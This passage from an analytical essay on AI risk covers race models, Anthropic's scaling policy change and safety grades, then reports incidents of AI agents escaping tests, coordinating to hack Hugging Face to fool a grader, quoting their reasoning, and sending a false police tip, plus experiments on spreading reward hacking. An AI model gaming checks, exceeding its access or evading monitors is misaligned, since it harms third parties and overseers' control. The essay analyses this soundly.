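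If a firm stands to lose 1,000, care is the better choice whatever its rival does. The firms are still rivals, but they have more to lose, perhaps because a court would make them pay or because the people in charge count the deaths of strangers as a loss of their own. Both incentives and values can change the outcome. But liability is limited because a company can't pay more than it owns, so preventing the largest disasters would also require values or direct regulation.

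The outcome depends on the ratio of the loss to the prize. In this game, both firms hurry if the loss from a disaster is less than 2.2 times the prize, and both are careful if it is more than about 2.9 times. Between those ratios, each firm does best by doing the opposite of its rival. Firms that are careful when they could lose 1,000 and win 100 would hurry again if the prize grew to 500. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to go public.

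### A more general race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 the team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

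Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is and that all *n* teams choose the same safety level. If one team lowers its level slightly, by ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, because the system works with probability *s* and the team values its own success *e* more than a rival's. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that is above 1.

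With μ and enmity both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, so the risk is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, the risk falls to zero. Reducing μ raises the risk, because a team can then gain more by skimping on precautions than by being skilled.

The payoffs in the two-firm game can be converted to this scale. If a disaster counts as 0 and a win as 1, losing to a rival counts as 0.5 when the game's original payoff for a disaster is −100, so enmity is 0.5. When that payoff is −1,000, losing counts as about 0.91 and enmity is only about 0.09. Profit, national rivalry, or a founder's belief that only his own company can be trusted with the technology can all raise enmity. The model therefore supports a claim about competition more directly than one about profit.

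Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. With two teams and both numbers at 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble. If every team's capability is public, the leader always wins, but it takes precautions only in proportion to its lead, so it takes few when the lead is narrow. Published test scores could therefore do harm by showing companies how close their rivals are.

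In the model, developers run a single race with one winner, and every precaution slows them down. In practice, AI companies release new systems every few months, and some customers prefer a safer product. The model shows how competition could make developers less careful, but finding out how often it does requires evidence about their conduct.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for preventing catastrophes. If a model gained certain dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons, the company would have to strengthen its safeguards. If it could not do so in time, it would pause development and deployment.

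Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place. But Anthropic did turn its commitment to protect future models against theft by hostile states into a recommendation for the whole industry. It also promised a public Risk Report every three to six months and a list of non-binding safety goals on which it would grade itself.

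Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in a post announcing the change: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company also cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation in a statement to Business Insider, as reported by Firstpost. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

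This is unusually direct evidence for the critics, because a developer named competition as a reason for weakening a safety commitment. But Anthropic changed its promise because it expected such pressure, and it concedes in the policy that a situation in which one company pauses while careless rivals overtake it "has not yet arisen".

The promise was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund found an escape clause in a footnote to the earlier policy. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They say Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its promise was binding. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

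Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to see the change more favourably, partly because the old rules gave the company an incentive not to notice danger. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, and competition would have strengthened that incentive. They prefer a company that openly admits it will not pause to one that keeps the promise on paper and finds reasons to think it doesn't apply. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

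Even if there is a race, Anthropic's argument about careless rivals depends on how much safer Anthropic would be as the leader. Suppose that in the two-firm game one firm is careful and its rival hurries. If the careful firm starts to hurry too, its chance of winning rises from 20% to 50%, but the immediate risk of disaster rises from 10% to 20%. Hurrying then makes the world safer overall only if the firm would be a much safer leader than its rival. If the rival would have a 60% chance of avoiding later disasters as leader, the firm would need a chance above 87%. A company may honestly believe that it is that much safer, but its rivals may believe the same about themselves.

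The new policy still contains two promises to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all competitors with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it can too. The first promise resembles the race model, in which a leader is careful in proportion to its lead. But companies seldom have clear evidence about a rival's unreleased work, and Anthropic itself decides whether either promise applies.

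The company has revised the policy several times since, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has moved some way back towards a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he argued that developers must slow the growth of AI's capabilities, and warned of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, he promised in a speech that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and that "we will not bend to either business nor political pressure" (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). The promise resembles the one Anthropic removed in February, although a speech is easier to forget than a written policy with a procedure for changing it.

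### The statement against Anthropic

The day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, led the release of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and that the company uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". In the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

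The signatories otherwise hold very different views on AI. Nate Soares, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, signed alongside Émile Torres, who considers the pursuit of such AI an ideology with roots in eugenics. Steven Pinker also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. So people can agree that a developer is behaving badly even if they disagree about what its machines might do. A few signatories run AI businesses and may have an interest in a competitor's reputation.

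According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the Center used its announcement to accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, dropping its commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The February policy confirms the second charge. The statement says Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly", but the company announced and explained the February change in public. Judging the lobbying charge would require comparing what Anthropic asked for with what each bill would have done, since a company may oppose a clause because it is costly or because it is badly written.

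In Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson answered the company's critics in general terms, saying it had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer could succeed commercially. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed it. They add that these policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Competitors can therefore copy precautions as well as shortcuts, though copying a policy is easier than delaying a product.

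Some insiders doubt that competition is producing a "race to the top" on safety. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September. According to Fortune (2026), he said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Coxon had seen more of the companies' work than most critics, but his account is one person's judgement of their priorities. NPR reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI called the competition a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said that more caution was warranted.

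### Grades for nine companies

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July, found large differences between companies in the same market, which suggests that competition alone does not determine how careful developers are. It graded nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks, which are written policies like Anthropic's. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Anthropic came first with a C+ and a score of 2.66. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, with scores of 0.65, 0.47 and 0.33. No company received an A in any area.

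The failing companies are American, Chinese and French, so national rules and culture don't easily explain the failures. Rankings also change quickly, with Meta rising from sixth to fourth since the previous edition and xAI falling from fourth to seventh. Managers therefore seem to have some freedom to decide how careful their company will be.

Karpf wrote in September that Anthropic, the company with the best grade, was winning the race and had been profitable for two consecutive quarters. Safety may attract customers, or a leading company may be able to take more precautions, as the race model predicts. Or the grades may partly measure how much companies disclose, since the reviewers relied on public data and what the companies told them. A developer that describes its tests in detail can score better than one that tests just as thoroughly but discloses little.

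Companies can differ in how careful they are while all becoming less careful, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) used the same index to report a general retreat. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also gradually reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Defence contracts bring in money, but governments also want the technology, and some executives think their country needs it.

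Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Customers of such companies can add whatever safety controls they need. That is a fair objection to some of the criteria, but it can't fully explain the failing grade, because Z.ai and Alibaba have also published many models' weights and did not fail. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, isn't neutral. Its founder, Max Tegmark, signed the statement against Anthropic four months after his institute ranked the company first. These positions are consistent if even the best company is not careful enough.

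### What the largest companies admit

Most companies that profit from AI don't develop the leading models. In *Unmitigated?* (October 2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues examined whether the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge the risks of AI. They studied the 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000.

The researchers searched each company's website, used a language model to screen almost 14,000 results, and kept 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model then coded each relevant passage against the 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, and people checked every classification. They also emailed 178 of the companies to ask for corrections or missing documents, and 16 replied.

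Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. An estimated 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%), which implies about 65% of those ranked below the top 100. The most valuable companies were therefore more open about risk, possibly because they publish more and face more scrutiny.

Companies also acknowledged different risks from the ones that worried experts. Almost no company mentioned competitive dynamics (a race to build and deploy AI at the expense of safety), although the experts in the earlier Delphi study had ranked this among the most severe risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Companies in the roles that experts considered most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it.

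A company in a race has good reason not to mention it, since an admission could attract regulators' attention and help someone suing the company. But a supermarket chain may not think it is racing to deploy AI, and discrimination is a familiar legal risk that companies already know how to describe. The percentages for general-purpose developers must also be based on fairly few companies, and they exclude several of the most important ones because they were not publicly traded.

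Saeri and colleagues measured what companies write, which is an imperfect guide to what they do. A company can manage a risk without writing about it, or describe one and do nothing about it. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and some companies in the sample help fund the researchers' institute. The researchers say no funder influenced the data or the analysis.

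### Cheap and expensive precautions

Competing companies do not always sacrifice safety. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, including programs that screen requests and answers. In its February post, Anthropic said it had been able to do this alone and at a reasonable cost.

A precaution can also make a model perform worse. Suppose a developer publishes its models' weights, so it can't rely on filters that a user could remove. Instead, it leaves material about cyberattacks out of the training data, and its new model scores 80% on a hacking test instead of 90%. Rivals could cite that result in their advertising. But if the developer's previous model had scored 40%, the new one would still be far better at hacking, and most customers don't choose a model for that skill. Such a case would show that a company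 in a race will sometimes accept a small disadvantage for safety, but not whether it would accept a large one.

The two-firm game doesn't show this difference because it offers only two choices, while real developers choose among hundreds of precautions. Competition probably puts little pressure on the precautions that are easy to adopt and the most pressure on those that delay a release or make a model much less useful. Anthropic's policy fits this pattern, since the company kept the safeguards it could already manage and dropped its promise to wait for the more demanding ones.

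### How to isolate the effect of profit

None of these cases isolates the effect of profit. In the months before Anthropic changed its policy, its models became more capable, its rivals improved and the political climate turned against regulation. Any of these changes might have led to the same decision, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without investors.

Profit and competition are also hard to separate, because AI companies usually face both. If two state laboratories with no profit motive skimped on safety while racing for military advantage, and a profit-seeking company with a secure monopoly did not, competition would be a more likely cause than profit.

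Researchers could use surprise releases to estimate how competition affects testing. Suppose they record how many days each company tests a finished model before releasing it, and one company unexpectedly releases a much better coding model. Its direct rivals then cut their average testing time from 40 days to 28, while companies that make medical AI cut theirs from 40 to 36. Testing may have become faster everywhere, which would explain the medical companies' four-day cut. The remaining eight days of the rivals' 12-day cut would be an estimate of the effect of competition. The researchers would need many such releases, and would have to check that the shorter tests were less thorough.

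Changes in a developer's ownership could provide more evidence of how profit affects safety. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor quoted by NPR, expects Anthropic's share price to react if the company makes safety decisions that hurt its earnings, which would give investors a reason to apply pressure. Staff also own shares, worth an estimated $232 billion in total. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of the company's seven directors and is meant to protect its mission, but the seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders could together dissolve the trust. However, owning shares could make some shareholders more cautious, because they would lose a great deal if a disaster destroyed the company.

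OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a share sale in June 2026, shortly after Anthropic, but then delayed its plans. Researchers could compare how testing time, safety staff and use of outside reviewers change at the two companies over the next few years. Two companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and OpenAI may have delayed for reasons that also affect its safety work. A better study would cover many technology companies that filed to sell shares, comparing those that went ahead with those that withdrew because the stock market happened to fall.

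This kind of comparison has worked in another field. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of British listed companies that cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8%, relative to similar European companies that did not have to report emissions, after the government required them to do so. For AI, the main obstacle is that testing time and safety budgets are mostly secret. Anthropic's Risk Reports could provide regular measurements for one company, but Anthropic chooses what to include. A regulator could require every large developer to report the same few figures, starting before the next companies sell their shares.

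## Do AI systems do harm that their developers did not intend?

Careful testing matters most if an AI system has learned something its developer did not intend. The claim that a machine's own goals explain none of the harm excludes that possibility.

Harm alone would not refute the claim. Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that people can call almost any bad result "unintended" afterwards unless somebody specified the intention beforehand. So the evidence has to start with conduct that the developer had ruled out, or plainly did not want, before it happened.

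The evidence for unintended harm would be stronger if the system's own output showed that the conduct was prohibited. Suppose a delivery robot drives across a flower bed. If nobody told it about flower beds, the fault lies in its instructions. But if its log reads "flower bed off limits, but route shorter", the robot received the instruction and something else determined the route. The evidence would also be stronger if the conduct returned after developers tried to remove it, because a single lapse could be an ordinary bug.

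### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, is a set of hacking exercises. In each one, an agent has to exploit a specific weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

The trouble had begun two months earlier, in May, when agents in training runs started leaving one another messages, although OpenAI meant them to work alone, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A team at OpenAI noticed the messages and forbidden internet access late that month, but the managers who later handled the problem did not know about the message board or grasp its importance. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym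 run and advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Staff repaired it, which wiped the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

The next day, agents set up a new message board and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems and took some internal data and four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

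Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then examined the records. They counted about 1,200 agents that used the board and about 700 that joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined.

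### The case for blaming the models

OpenAI says the agents' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The instructions support that description, because OpenAI had stated what it wanted before anything went wrong. According to Wijk and colleagues, each agent was told to use only the specified weakness and warned that it would fail if it used another route.

Many agents also acknowledged the limit in the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. Großmann quotes one that called the attack "outside intended scope", observed that its task was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway, and concluded, "We should continue". Another wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused, but carried on when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical". Written reasoning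 can leave out what drives a model's behaviour, but these passages make it hard to argue that the agents simply lacked the information.

The agents' goal is also hard to trace to anything OpenAI had requested. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the exercises. They had also read about the test online and inferred that a grader would check how they got each answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they got their answers, so they could have handed them in days earlier, and the attack added nothing to their scores.

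*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported the day after OpenAI's disclosure that Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said. In his view, the system cheated as a way out of a hard task. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, thought "rogue" was fair. He meant that the model's behaviour had gone far beyond what OpenAI intended, not that it had developed malicious goals. He said hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

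Woodward is right that the agents never took up a project unrelated to the test. But OpenAI wanted to find out whether the agents could exploit a certain weakness, while the agents pursued a passing grade. Pursuing the grade at the expense of the task is reward hacking, and the technical threat model starts from this kind of gap between what developers want and what a system pursues. The agents did cheat, and their cheating was a case of misalignment.

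### The case for blaming OpenAI

OpenAI made most of the choices that allowed the attack. It ran the models with reduced safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. It used monitors that read agents' reasoning on much of its other work, but not on these tests. By its own estimate, those monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) cites an employee who said that the company tested models on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety contractor for OpenAI who has audited systems used in nuclear plants, told Booth that such plants often physically disconnect their critical systems from the internet. OpenAI's test environment was still connected to a service for downloading software.

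The choice of test mattered too. The test had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs are impossible to exploit in the required way. Those 198 exercises made up 22% of the test but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also let some agents work on a hopeless task for days.

After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same exercises. Attempts could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This is good evidence that the setting made a large difference, although the figure comes from OpenAI and makes its own product look safer.

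OpenAI also limited what outsiders could find out. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company working on seven agreed questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well the safeguards worked. They could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information and removed some about that model's training. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and say it removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, because there was far too much material for three people to read, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI's own report left out the exact prompt.

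The missing information about training matters most, because developers' decisions shape a model's behaviour through training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR would want investigators in a full inquiry to run the models, search the training data for similar incidents, and retrain a model without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

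### What neither explanation covers alone

Critics who blame the models can cite the rule against other routes and the reasoning in which agents acknowledged going beyond it. That evidence doesn't explain why the trouble occurred mostly in impossible exercises, or why ChatGPT's ordinary set-up nearly eliminated it. The case against OpenAI rests on the absent monitors, the June alert and the impossible exercises. These explain why nobody stopped the attack, but not why agents that could not solve an exercise attacked a company instead of reporting failure.

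Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that developers had run tests like this for years, but that the models were now more capable. If so, practices that had been tolerable became dangerous as the models improved. This is a criticism of OpenAI for not adapting, but it depends on the models having become more capable. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

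Both explanations apply to the main model's training, which took place while the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI found that attempts to probe beyond the limits of the task became more common during one training run, and that training then reinforced them, which may have made the model more likely to do the same in July. If the company had acted on what its staff saw in May, the model might have learned to behave differently. By July, cleaning up the test environment was no longer enough. Staff had wiped the first board, but agents built another a day after the tests restarted.

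### Vaid's experiments on cheating

Nobody can repeat what happened in July with a different model or a better-supervised test, but experiments with smaller stakes can vary the model and the supervision separately. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) did this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each design and its predictions in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One of the tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. Agents were instructed not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test. It could also cheat, for example by writing code that detected the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

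Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' submissions, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each one. In the first round, while the record was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given that sentence, while team agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 when it was removed.

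Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The table shows how often agents cheated in a further experiment, which varied both the model and the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
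| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Each row of the table shows one model in different settings, so the columns compare models in the same setting. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate by 77 percentage points. With one accepted cheat in view, gpt-5.6-terra's rate was 38 percentage points lower than gpt-5.6-luna's. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Both the model and the setting affected the result, and the size of each effect depended on the other.

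Approval made the cheating spread faster. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But agents also copied cheats that nobody had approved. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. One likely reason is that the record showed them a method that worked. An honest agent's warning helped much more if it came before the approval. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the teammate's cheat had no label, and 82% when it was labeled as accepted.

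Vaid also planted one persistently cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on their next problem in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%), but the difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The models' weights never changed, so the behaviour that spread depended on what each agent had just read.

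The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that OpenAI's agents would probably not have found the message board in the July incident unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have gathered agents that would have misbehaved anyway. That explanation can't account for the jump in cheating after Vaid's agents saw an accepted cheat, because Vaid decided which agents saw one. It is still unclear how much of the July attack came from cheating spreading in this way.

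The experiments were also much milder than the attack. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, nobody was harmed, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results don't rank developers reliably either. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### Unintended actions at Anthropic

Similar behaviour has appeared at other companies. In May 2026 METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied models and information for the study.

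Anthropic later found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Those facts suggest that people were at fault, but when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm.

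Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately left internet access on when it tested the same model, Mythos 5. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Hacking tests require aggressive behaviour, so they may exaggerate how often it occurs elsewhere. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) also covers more ordinary work. It reports that Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the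 harm minimal and attributed most cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping.

In the best-known case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model submitted a tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders that said, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its instructions to the model had ruled out logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms.

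The false witness statement is weaker evidence against the exclusive claim than the July break-in, because filling in a form was arguably part of the job. Nobody asked for a false statement, but nobody had defined the limits of the job either. A Korean summary on the developer forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), reports Anthropic's view that clearer limits in the task descriptions might have prevented some of the failures. The company added that it can't rely on perfect instructions, because people give AI systems ambiguous tasks every day.

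Haiku sent the tip on 18 July. Police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident.

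The delay shows that Anthropic let agents act on strangers' websites without monitoring that could promptly catch a false police report. The company in effect conceded this by switching off live internet access in all its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A similar delay occurred in its hacking tests, where an early search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set that included an incident from January. Staff found that set only in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, and a first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review. The company had kept the evidence, but there was too much for staff to read. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since built a program that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person.

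Diane Vaughan found that NASA engineers had seen the warning signs and learned to accept them. Slow detection is a different failure, though OpenAI's response to its June alert is closer to her account. The Philadelphia case does not show that anyone at Anthropic hid the tip or that competition caused the delay. Anthropic itself disclosed the case, and the same delay at a less open company might not have become a scandal.

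### The exclusive claim and the causal claim

The July break-in is enough to reject the claim that AI risk lies only in developers and institutions. OpenAI had prohibited the conduct, and agents acknowledged in their reasoning that it was out of bounds. They were looking for a way to fool a check that did not exist, and any explanation of the attack based on OpenAI's choices must also include that aim.

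There is less evidence that this kind of cheating survives efforts to remove it. OpenAI's repairs in early July changed the agents' surroundings rather than the model, and Kutasov and colleagues have shown that training can sharply reduce misbehaviour in tests. OpenAI says it is now rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is impossible. If that works, such cheating may become rare, although it has already happened.

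Someone could still defend the exclusive claim by counting only goals unrelated to any task that people assigned, and none of these incidents shows such a goal. Anthropic says that in its four hacking cases the models never strayed from their assigned exercises and sometimes tried to stop. But this narrower claim is little reassurance, because the technical threat model requires only that a system pursue a badly specified task too far.

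The evidence is much more consistent with the weaker causal claim that human choices or institutions explain most of the harm. OpenAI chose the test, the safeguards and the monitoring, and its training produced the tendency to cheat. In Vaid's experiments, one sentence in the instructions made cheating several times more common. But neither the incident nor the experiments show that such choices explain most of the harm.

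Comparisons between developers have so far given mixed results. Anthropic got the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, but its models still did things it had not intended, which counts against the idea that carelessness explains most of the problem. In Anthropic's four hacking cases, though, each model acted alone and concealed nothing, while hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together and some altered records of their own actions. Greater care may explain part of that difference, but so may the different models and tests the companies were using.

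## How do the critiques compare with one another and with technical threat models?

OpenAI's agents and OpenAI's choices both contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, but critics from each tradition would look for the cause in a different place. The table compares the four traditions with the technical threat model. Its last column gives an observation that would count against each view, because a view that fits every outcome can't help anyone choose a remedy.

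| View | Where the cause lies | How harm comes about | Remedy | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | Human purposes narrowed to efficiency, control and profit | A few companies build their own values into systems that everyone depends on | Shared moral standards, and accountability at every stage | Developers with openly agreed purposes and clear accountability do as much harm as others |
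| Humanist | People's readiness to give up judgement | Systems repeat old decisions, and people forget how to make better ones | Tools and habits that keep people practising judgement | People who rely on AI for years judge as well as those who don't |
| Marxist | Private ownership and competition between owners | Owners use AI against workers, or competition forces them to | Collective ownership and organised labour | Public developers without rivals are no more careful than private ones |
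| Science and technology studies (STS) | Networks of powerful firms and officials, and the routines of organisations | The powerful set the agenda, and organisations miss or accept warning signs | Limits on the largest firms, outside review, slower and simpler systems | Laboratories with outside review and well-separated systems have just as many accidents |
| Technical threat model | The gap between what developers want and what training produces | A capable system pursues an unintended aim and resists correction | Better training, testing and monitoring, with delay until they work | Very capable systems keep to their instructions even where breaking them would pay |

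The table simplifies the positions it compares. Marxists, for example, disagree about whether owners choose the harm. The observation in the religious row is relevant only to factual claims, not to Leo XIV's moral ones. Most of the observations also require comparing similar systems, because a public developer with a weak model would have few serious accidents however careless it was. The observation for the technical threat model is especially hard to make if systems can recognise when they are being tested.

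### Three test cases

Invented cases separate the views more clearly, because each case can leave out a cause that some of the views rely on.

Suppose a public ambulance service has no shareholders and no competitors. Its managers ask residents what they want, and the residents want help to arrive quickly. The service trains a dispatch program by scoring the average time between logging a call and an ambulance's arrival. The program learns to hold back calls from remote villages and log them only when an ambulance is close. The records then show an eight-minute wait for a villager who waited 25 minutes, so the average improves even though people are dying.

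Suppose a company has an AI system that does almost all office work better than people can. The system does exactly what the board asks and never cheats. A handful of shareholders decide who may use it and at what price.

In a final scenario, thousands of firms, newspapers, parties and ministries each have an obedient system. Each organization gets better results by letting its system decide more, and those that keep people in charge lose customers or votes. Thirty years later people still own shares and vote, but what they want hardly affects what happens.

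| Does the view foresee the harm? | Ambulance service | Company with few owners | Competing organisations |
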